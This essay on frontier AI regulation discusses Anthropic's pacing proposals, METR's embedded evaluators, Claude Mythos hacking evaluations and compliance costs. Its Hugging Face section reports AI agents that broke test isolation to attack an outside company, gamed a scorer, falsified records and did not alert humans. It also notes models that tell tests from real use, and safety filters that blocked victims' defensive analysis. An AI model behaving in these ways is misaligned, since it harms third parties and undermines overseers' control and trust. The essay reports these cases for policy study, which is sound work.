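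These deadlines are useful because anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but most of them are for setting things up. The standards due in January are internal, and the White House wording, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies only to "aim" for the board meeting.

### Why one company can't slow down alone

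Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written the most detailed argument from inside the industry for going beyond voluntary action. He is not neutral, because Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026 and competes directly with the companies he wants governments to restrain. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, adds that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, and concludes that the industry shouldn't set the pace. Others suspect that slower progress would simply protect the leading companies.

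In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind that September. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wants developers to improve their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up, but he doesn't want to halt training.

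Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or act independently in any serious way, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. Current models do show such behaviour. He thinks that one or two more years to study it before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

Competition makes it hard for companies to slow down voluntarily. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by waiting six weeks. He adds that some joint slowdowns would be "legally challenging" without government support. He doesn't name the law in his summary, but competition law is an obvious problem, since an agreement between rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel.

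Amodei also thinks falling behind would weaken Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy, in which a careful company shows that good practices are affordable and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he admits that the strategy works best for the company in front, but that being in front also speeds up everyone else. This may accurately describe Anthropic's position, but any company that believed itself more careful than the others could use the same argument to justify racing.

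His September plan had three steps, which didn't have to happen strictly in order. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could verify its promises. Companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic took the first step, which was the only one it could take by itself.

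The November essay proposed five principles for legislation. Anthropic has taken some action of its own that corresponds to each:

| What the law would require | What Anthropic has done without a law |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Publishes risk reports, with some passages redacted |
| Testing and auditing | Uses METR, SecureBio and Accenture as outside evaluators |
| Embedded evaluators | Gave six METR staff employee-like access in October 2026 |
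| A speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement | Will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones |
| Pacing the frontier | Delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027 |

Amodei says that no incident caused the delay. During the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The fixes are a real benefit, but they also mean that a company with a better safety framework than any of its rivals had that many issues to fix.

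Amodei would make federal law mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed every regulation. This is the ordinary negligence standard, which is easier on developers than the strict liability Weil wants.

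The 14-day wait has attracted the most criticism. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. For the sake of argument, Häggström assumes that AI needs six more generations after self-improvement takes off. Waits of 14 days would then add at most 12 weeks in total, and might add less because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

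### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are the most original of these measures. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, now has six people working with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but it can show the evidence to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto those conclusions. It can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

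Amodei compares this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, though a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges doubts that an accountant with such ties could legally audit a company. ARI would keep the banking model but use government examiners who work inside the AI companies and are backed by penalties.

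One case has already tested what METR's access can achieve. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

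METR published this in November, less than two months after Amodei called for a slowdown. An outsider needed access to the private report to correct the impression the public version gave. But Brinsa (2026) complains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence. METR also had no power to do anything about Anthropic's acceleration beyond reporting it.

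### Do good practices spread fast enough?

The best argument for voluntary commitments is speed. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in mid-September. By the end of the month, six companies had promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and by mid-October METR's staff had their access. California took 15 months to get from the veto of SB 1047 to a lighter law in force. Companies can also try an idea on a small scale and drop it if it fails, which is hard for legislators to do.

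Voluntary practice can also become the basis for law. The commitments that companies made in Seoul led to the frameworks that California and the EU now rely on, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the voluntary commitments and the later laws take broadly similar approaches. When one company shows that a precaution is feasible, its rivals have a harder time arguing otherwise to legislators.

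Amodei says the pressure to copy can be strong even without legislators. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. This is his own account, but it is plausible. The pressure should be strongest for practices that job candidates can see and rivals can adopt easily. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who supports strict rules on models, has a different objection. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he thinks that even the "top" of this race is far too low, and that Anthropic draws others into a faster race to superintelligence while trying to reach it.

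There is less evidence that companies keep their promises when doing so hurts them. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. Anthropic's six-week delay points the other way, because it probably did hurt the company. But 2026 is an imperfect test of self-regulation, because the government had already restricted one of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold one back in June, which gave both companies reason to show that they could restrain themselves.

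The clearest comparison comes from Amodei, who recommends that frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors. Anthropic, acting on its own, will wait 14. He calls this an experiment and says the wait may get longer, and a company might sensibly start small with any new practice. But he is judging the same danger in both cases, and the difference is about what one would expect if a careful company can be only a fraction as cautious as it thinks it should be until its rivals have to be careful too.

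## Is the evidence of catastrophic risk strong enough to act on?

If competition stops companies from being as careful as they think they should be, a law could make them all more careful at once. Whether that is worth doing depends on how real the danger is. No AI system has yet caused mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control, so nobody can calculate a rate from past catastrophes. The evidence is indirect and comes from what models can do in tests, how they behave when nobody has told them to misbehave, and the smaller harms they have already caused.

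### The scientific review

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest summary of what researchers know. Yoshua Bengio led the work, more than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated its advisers. It covers three kinds of risk: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Misuse is already common. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* lists fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent. Help with biological or chemical weapons would be far worse, but the evidence there mostly shows that models can give detailed technical guidance that might make an attack easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing AI tools for biology. Neither finding shows that an amateur could now build a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment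 and practical skill.

Today's AI malfunctions include invented facts and faulty code. A catastrophic malfunction would be a system acting against its developer's wishes with nobody able to stop it. The most troubling finding about this risk is that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. A model could behave well in a test and differently afterwards, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

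Systemic risks, such as damage to the labour market, come from many people using AI at once. They could be very serious but, like biased hiring software, they are mostly outside the scope of rules against catastrophe.

### Claude Mythos

The evidence of dangerous capabilities is strongest for finding flaws in software. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

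Anthropic chose not to release the model to the general public. Instead, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to 11 large organisations and more than 40 others so that they could repair important software first. Six months later, it opened a newer version to security professionals who pass its checks.

A company has an interest in describing its product as powerful, so outside tests matter. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network for models to take over, which requires 32 steps and which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished in 3 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities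 advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation that the first version had failed to complete.

The simulated networks had no defenders, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. This limits the finding, though many hospitals and schools aren't well defended.

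The speed of improvement surprised the institute as well. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed better than even the faster rate predicted. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* says nobody yet knows whether this is a new trend or a one-time jump.

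### The Hugging Face incident

Mythos is evidence about capability. The events of July 2026 are evidence about behaviour.

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI gave a set of hacking puzzles called ExploitGym to thousands of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by taking many actions on their own. It reduced their safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated computer, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

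OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents had found a way to get the answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The scorer didn't actually check how agents got their answers, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

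The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI's later account is more serious. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The incident did not affect customer data at OpenAI.

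OpenAI could have caught this earlier. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what that meant. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection four days later.

### What did the agents intend?

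METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, using the text they wrote to themselves while working. An automated reading of that text found that 97 cited gaining access to the scorer, or information about it, as a reason for joining, and 21 cited helping other agents.

Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One agent refused to take part, and another persuaded a third agent not to email a real researcher under false pretences, but more than 90% of the agents that were already exchanging messages joined the attack. METR found between three and six agents in about 1,300 transcripts that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

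The agents worked hard to deceive the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small falsified records. But METR found only rare, weak signs that the agents were trying to deceive people. In the clearest cases, an agent wrote a bland, false description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's files.

None of this shows a plan to gain power or hurt anyone. It also doesn't rule out worse behaviour in other circumstances, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. METR had too much text to read by hand, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and METR couldn't rule out that the model's analysis was misleading.

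Security specialists and safety researchers drew different lessons. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised calm, partly because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards and so was measuring the models' limits, not their normal behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* replied that people who play it down are missing the point, since safety researchers had warned about exactly this: an AI that pursues its instructions in ways nobody wanted. Astral Codex Ten's reading fits the evidence better, because reduced safeguards explain why the agents were willing to hack, but not why they hacked a company nobody had told them to attack.

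The argument about intent also matters less for regulation than it seems to, because a person can reject every human-sounding description of these systems and still think them too unreliable to sell. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objected in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026) to a popular retelling that described the agents as a series of "civilizations". Six weeks later, after news of similar trouble at Anthropic, Marcus wanted AI agents with internet access taken off the market.

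### AI as a normal technology

The best-known sceptics about catastrophe are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet. They argued that AI is a tool that people can govern much as they have governed other tools, and that thinking of it as a separate species leads to bad policy. They didn't mean that its effects would be small.

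*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI's effects will be slow to arrive. It separates invention, innovation and diffusion, which Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates with the work of lawyers. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool. Invention can be fast while diffusion stays slow, because organisations have to change how they work and deal with regulation. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades", which would leave society time to notice and correct problems.

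This argument is less reassuring about attackers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay written after the Mythos announcement in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that criminals can use a new tool without the kind of reorganisation a law firm needs. On misuse, they rely instead on the argument that defenders can keep up if society invests in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

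For software, resilience means rewarding people who report flaws, repairing them faster, and paying for AI-assisted testing at schools, hospitals and power companies. For biology, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI. Defenders ended up benefiting from earlier automatic tools, which anyone could download and which have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful; for a while, 15-year-olds could take down major websites.

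They consider restriction brittle because it relies on a single barrier. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are widely known. They estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce for longer would need increasingly strong powers, such as approving each release or restricting open-weight models.

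The attack on Hugging Face supports part of this argument because it shows that restrictions can leave defenders worse equipped than the people or programs attacking them. When the company's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. The staff had to use an open-weight model instead.

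But resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government is bad at all of this. Building resilience also takes time. Anthropic held back Mythos to give defenders that time, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that voluntary testing before release could do the same. Restrictions conflict with resilience mainly when they are meant to last.

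Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in September 2026 with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They look for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community, which largely sees the incidents as a crisis of alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. They don't treat the Hugging Face incident as a freak event, and they mention other cases from OpenAI's tests, including agents that used an old wiki to communicate and agents that attacked a public software repository.

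The incident is a problem for the argument that AI's slow diffusion limits the risk. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and no customer had adopted, so slow adoption did not protect anyone from them.

It also makes some regulation easier to defend on the sceptics' own terms. Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. By that standard, a law requiring developers to contain their own agents during tests would hardly be extraordinary. The harm has been demonstrated since July 2026, the burden would fall on the developers running the agents, and a legislature would pass the law in the normal way.

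### Too early or too late

People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about when to act. Early rules may lock in measures that don't work, but if regulators wait, the damage may happen first. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem for new technologies in general in 1980. He argued that a technology is easy to control before its effects are known, but hard to control by the time they become clear.

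Acting on early evidence and waiting for better evidence both carry risks. The AI Security Institute replaced its November 2025 estimate within three months, so a law based on that estimate would soon have relied on an outdated figure. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once it turns out to be dangerous, and if cyber abilities double every 4.7 months, they double three times in the 15 months that California took to replace its vetoed bill.

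*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, is the most careful official attempt to answer this question. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for expert advice after vetoing SB 1047, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the work. They argued that evidence includes simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies, as well as harm that has already happened. For example, nobody needed to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

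The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also draws on the history of tobacco, where companies knew about the danger long before the public did. When the people with the best evidence have a reason to hide it, more evidence can take a long time to appear. The report therefore recommends rules that help reveal evidence: disclosure of safety practices, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and a system for reporting incidents. California put several of these ideas into SB 53.

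A disclosure rule handles the first danger well because it imposes little burden if the risk turns out to be small, but it handles the second only if someone acts on the information disclosed.

### What is a 1% risk worth?

The evidence may support only a small probability of catastrophe. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how much it is worth spending to reduce a small risk.

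The calculation uses the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. That is a standard figure for the United States. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than American output per person in 2024 (about $86,000). Spread over 20 years, it is more than 5% of income every year.

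Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Spending is unlikely to eliminate the risk from AI, so Jones also builds a model in which the effectiveness of spending is uncertain. In that model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, that is roughly $290 billion a year.

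The answer depends heavily on the size of the risk and the share of it that spending can remove, and nobody knows either well. The table applies the same simple arithmetic to different guesses, with a life valued at $10 million and no discounting.

| Chance of death from AI over 20 years | Share of the risk that spending removes | Worth to each person | Yearly spending that would break even |
|---|---|---|---|
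| 1% | All of it | $100,000 | 5.8% of GDP |
| 1% | One fifth | $20,000 | 1.2% of GDP |
| 1% | One tenth | $10,000 | 0.6% of GDP |
| 0.1% | All of it | $10,000 | 0.6% of GDP |
| 0.1% | One tenth | $1,000 | 0.06% of GDP |

Informed people disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of prediction, put it at 0.38%. How much an AI safety programme would reduce the risk is even less certain, because nobody has seen one prevent a catastrophe.

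The results also depend on the value assigned to a life, and halving that value halves every result. Economists estimate it from much smaller risks, such as from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs, so it may not apply to a risk as large as 1%. Giving weight to future generations would raise the results, perhaps enormously. The arithmetic also leaves out what people would lose if caution delayed useful AI.

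Most of this uncertainty hardly matters for cheap measures. A testing and reporting law that cost Americans $1 billion a year for 20 years would be worth the money if it lowered each person's chance of death by about 1 in 170,000. A policy costing 1% of GDP a year over the same period would have to lower it by about 1 in 580. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1 in 1,000 should reject the expensive policy even if it worked perfectly, but should accept the cheap one if it removed a hundredth of the risk.

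### Precaution, cost-benefit analysis or more evidence

There are broadly three ways to write a rule when the size of a danger is unknown, and they would have treated OpenAI's July 2026 tests quite differently.

| | What the rule requires | What it would have meant for OpenAI's tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary | The developer must show that an activity is safe before starting it | No tests with reduced safeguards until someone had confirmed that the agents couldn't get out | Proof of safety may be impossible, so harmless work stops too |
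| Cost-benefit | A precaution is compulsory if it prevents more expected harm than it costs | Stronger isolation, if the expected damage justified the expense | The answer depends on probabilities that nobody knows |
| Evidence-gathering | The developer must test, keep records, report incidents and admit investigators | A report in May, if staff recognised what they had seen, and a full investigation in July | It stops nothing by itself |

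Precaution makes most sense where a mistake is permanent and the safeguard does little harm. It suits decisions about publishing the parameters of a model that might help build a weapon, because a delay of a few months does little harm compared with an error that nobody can reverse. But precaution is too blunt as a general rule. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), Marcus compares agents to cars with defective brakes and calls for a recall. That would remove many useful products, yet it wouldn't have prevented most of the attack on Hugging Face, because the main model behind it was never on the market.

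Cost-benefit analysis is better at rejecting bad ideas than at choosing between good ones. It shows that very costly rules are justified only if the estimated risk is high or there is good evidence that the rules work. It also strongly supports cheap rules that produce evidence, because better estimates improve every later decision.

METR's work shows why such rules may need legal force. OpenAI invited the investigators and shared a great deal with them, but also set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from the report. METR admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have to worry about being invited back. In late July, just before it began work at OpenAI, METR urged companies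 to log all such incidents and investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Gathering evidence can also become an excuse for never acting. Legislators can reduce that danger by deciding in advance which findings will trigger stricter duties. For example, the law could require a developer whose agents break out of a test to stop similar tests until an outsider has checked the repairs. The evidence available in 2026 already justifies such a rule. Justifying a general halt to training would take a much higher estimate of the risk, or much more confidence that the halt would work.

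## How much would regulation slow useful AI?

Companies spend money to comply with a safety rule. If the rule delays a model, people also lose whatever the model would have done for them in the meantime.

That loss could be enormous. About 10 million people die of cancer every year. If AI eventually cut that number by a tenth, each month of delay would mean about 80,000 more deaths. These deaths are also much harder to see than those caused by an accident or by a criminal who uses a model to shut down a hospital, because nobody can identify the patients who die because a treatment arrives a year late. Officials get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for making everyone wait, so even an honest and competent regulator has a reason to delay too much.

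The British government made a milder version of this argument in March 2023. Its white paper said that acting early on models like the one behind ChatGPT would risk "stifling innovation, preventing AI adoption", according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, replied that having no rules can hold back innovation too, because businesses don't know what they will have to comply with later.

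### When is a delay worth it?

A delay is worth it if

reduction in the probability of catastrophe × cost of the catastrophe > months of delay × benefits lost per month.

The table applies this to a one-month delay and a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion.

| Benefits lost per month | Reduction in probability needed to break even | If the risk is 1%, the delay must remove | If the risk is 0.1%, the delay must remove |
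|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.01 percentage points | 1% of it | 10% of it |
| $10 billion | 0.1 percentage points | 10% of it | All of it |
| $100 billion | 1 percentage point | All of it | More than all of it, so the delay is never worth it |

Whether a delay is worth it depends heavily on how much risk it removes. A three-month delay at $10 billion a month costs $30 billion. If the risk is 1% and three months of testing would halve it, the delay is worth it because it prevents $50 billion of expected harm. Removing a fifth of the risk would prevent only $20 billion, less than the delay costs. Nobody has measured how much risk a month of testing removes, so people who agree on every other number can still reach opposite conclusions.

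How much benefit is lost depends on what the rule delays. If it delays a single release, customers keep using the previous model and lose only the improvement. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue from all its products was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $5.7 billion a month. One new model probably adds only a fraction of that, although customers may gain much more than they pay. The loss from delaying a single release therefore probably falls between the figures in the first two rows.

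A rule that slows every developer is much more expensive, because all later advances arrive late as well. If the delay is a month, the total loss is a month of the benefits that mature AI will provide. If mature AI adds 4% to American output, that loss is about $100 billion, which puts the delay in the bottom row.

Even so, delaying the whole frontier can be worthwhile if the catastrophe is bad enough. In the cancer example, both the harm and the benefit of delay can be counted in lives. A month's delay that leads to 80,000 deaths would save as many lives, on average, if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by about 1 in 10,000.

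Each extra month of delay should be justified separately, because the first weeks of testing probably find the most serious problems. A first month may be worthwhile when a fourth is not. Ben Lorica, a data scientist who thinks the odds of catastrophe are fairly low and is wary of new regulation, accepts short delays to finish safety tests. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026), he is less convinced by proposals that a company should offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using it in its own research. Public use might not reveal the dangers of giving the model access to the company's research tools. A month spent waiting for an understaffed agency to start its review delays useful AI as much as a month of testing does, without reducing the risk.

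### What regulation did to other industries

Drug approval is the classic example of regulation slowing innovation. Before 1962, an American company had to show that a new drug was safe. It could then sell the drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within a set period. Amendments passed that year also required evidence that the drug worked, and made companies wait for explicit approval.

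The economist Sam Peltzman measured the effect of the 1962 drug amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the amendments and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to project how many drugs would have appeared without the new rules, and attributed nearly the whole drop to the rules. He concluded that they left patients worse off overall, by about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on prescription drugs would have.

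Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and suggested that companies may have already made the easier discoveries. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate the effect of regulation from other causes by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were lighter. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British decline reflects the causes that both countries shared, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. That is a large effect, but the comparison also suggests that much of the American decline had other causes, whereas Peltzman had blamed the amendments for nearly all of it.

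Drug regulation also provides the best-known case of a delay that was worth it. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States, because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence. But Kelsey did this under the older law, so the 1962 amendments weren't necessary to prevent that disaster.

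A later reform shows that delay depends partly on staffing. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that allowed the FDA to hire more reviewers and work faster. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that quicker access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at about 56,000 years of life at most.

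This evidence applies best to licensing, and much less to a law like California's, which requires no approval and no proof that a model is useful. Tests of an AI model can also be much quicker than clinical trials, in which researchers have to wait for patients to get better or worse.

The GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, affected a very different kind of business. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect in May 2018, and developers launched half as many new apps as before in the quarters that followed. The researchers estimated, using a model of the app market, that the law would reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third in the long run, without counting the value of better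 privacy.

The study depends heavily on timing because almost any app could have European users, leaving no clearly unaffected group for comparison. But the changes were large and sudden, so it is hard to attribute them entirely to something else. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users. The greater loss came from apps that nobody launched, since a few of them would have become popular and nobody could tell in advance which ones.

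These results don't carry over well to frontier developers, which spend billions of dollars a year. Many apps earn so little that a few days of legal work can wipe out their profit. The study is more useful as a warning against extending frontier rules to thousands of small companies that adapt other people's models. New York's RAISE Act originally risked this because it also covered models built on frontier models, according to *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025).

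The French study has the strongest design of the three. French companies take on many extra legal duties towards their workers when they reach 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, 2023) found that an unusually low share of companies just below that size innovated. When demand for their products rose, these companies also increased their patenting less than others, presumably because growth would bring them under the rules. The paper estimated that the rules work like a 2.5% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. The loss was in small improvements, with no sign of a fall in radical inventions.

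Frontier laws have thresholds too, and a developer could keep a training run just below 10^26 FLOP to avoid the laws' duties. But a company competing to build the world's best model has little reason to limit its training to avoid paperwork. The French result is more relevant to companies a little way behind the frontier, and then only if the duties are expensive.

### What the new laws cost a developer

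The available estimates, which come from both sides of the debate, suggest that complying with the duties costs little. The Future Society, a nonprofit, published its estimate while arguing for stricter European rules. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, published his while criticising New York's bill.

| Rule | Estimated burden on one developer |
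|---|---|
| The European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, 2023 | About €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP |
| A US reporting rule proposed under President Biden | 333 hours a year by the official estimate, or 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year according to chatbots |
| New York's RAISE Act as drafted in June 2025 | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 a year after that, according to chatbots |

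The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest version of the Act then under negotiation. For the largest models, it assumed five extra staff working for just over five months at San Francisco salaries, plus outside evaluation, documentation and quality management. The total was 0.07% of the investment needed to build such a model. For a model trained with a hundredth of the computation, the share was 1.34%.

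In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked chatbots to read the New York bill and estimate the hours a company would need to comply. Their answers are weak evidence of the cost, and Rinehart takes their wide range as a sign that nobody can predict it. Official estimates may be no better. Industry groups said the official estimate of 333 hours was far too low, and Rinehart describes a government review that found one paperwork estimate too low by up to $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

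But even if these estimates are ten times too low, compliance would still cost much less than developing a frontier model. If a company paid $400 for each of the 2,810 hours, complying with the New York bill would cost $1.1 million in the first year. A training run large enough to fall under California's law costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, according to *SB 53 FAQs*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of training programmes for the 2026 generation of frontier models in the hundreds of millions, and projects $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That spending covers serving customers as well as training, and averages about $2 million an hour, so the first year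 of complying with the New York bill would cost about as much as half an hour of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure.

Some estimates put the percentage much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add 17% to development costs. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's statistical office estimated the cost of compliance for a high-risk system at about $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year afterwards. These costs can seriously burden a small company making medical software, but they are tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

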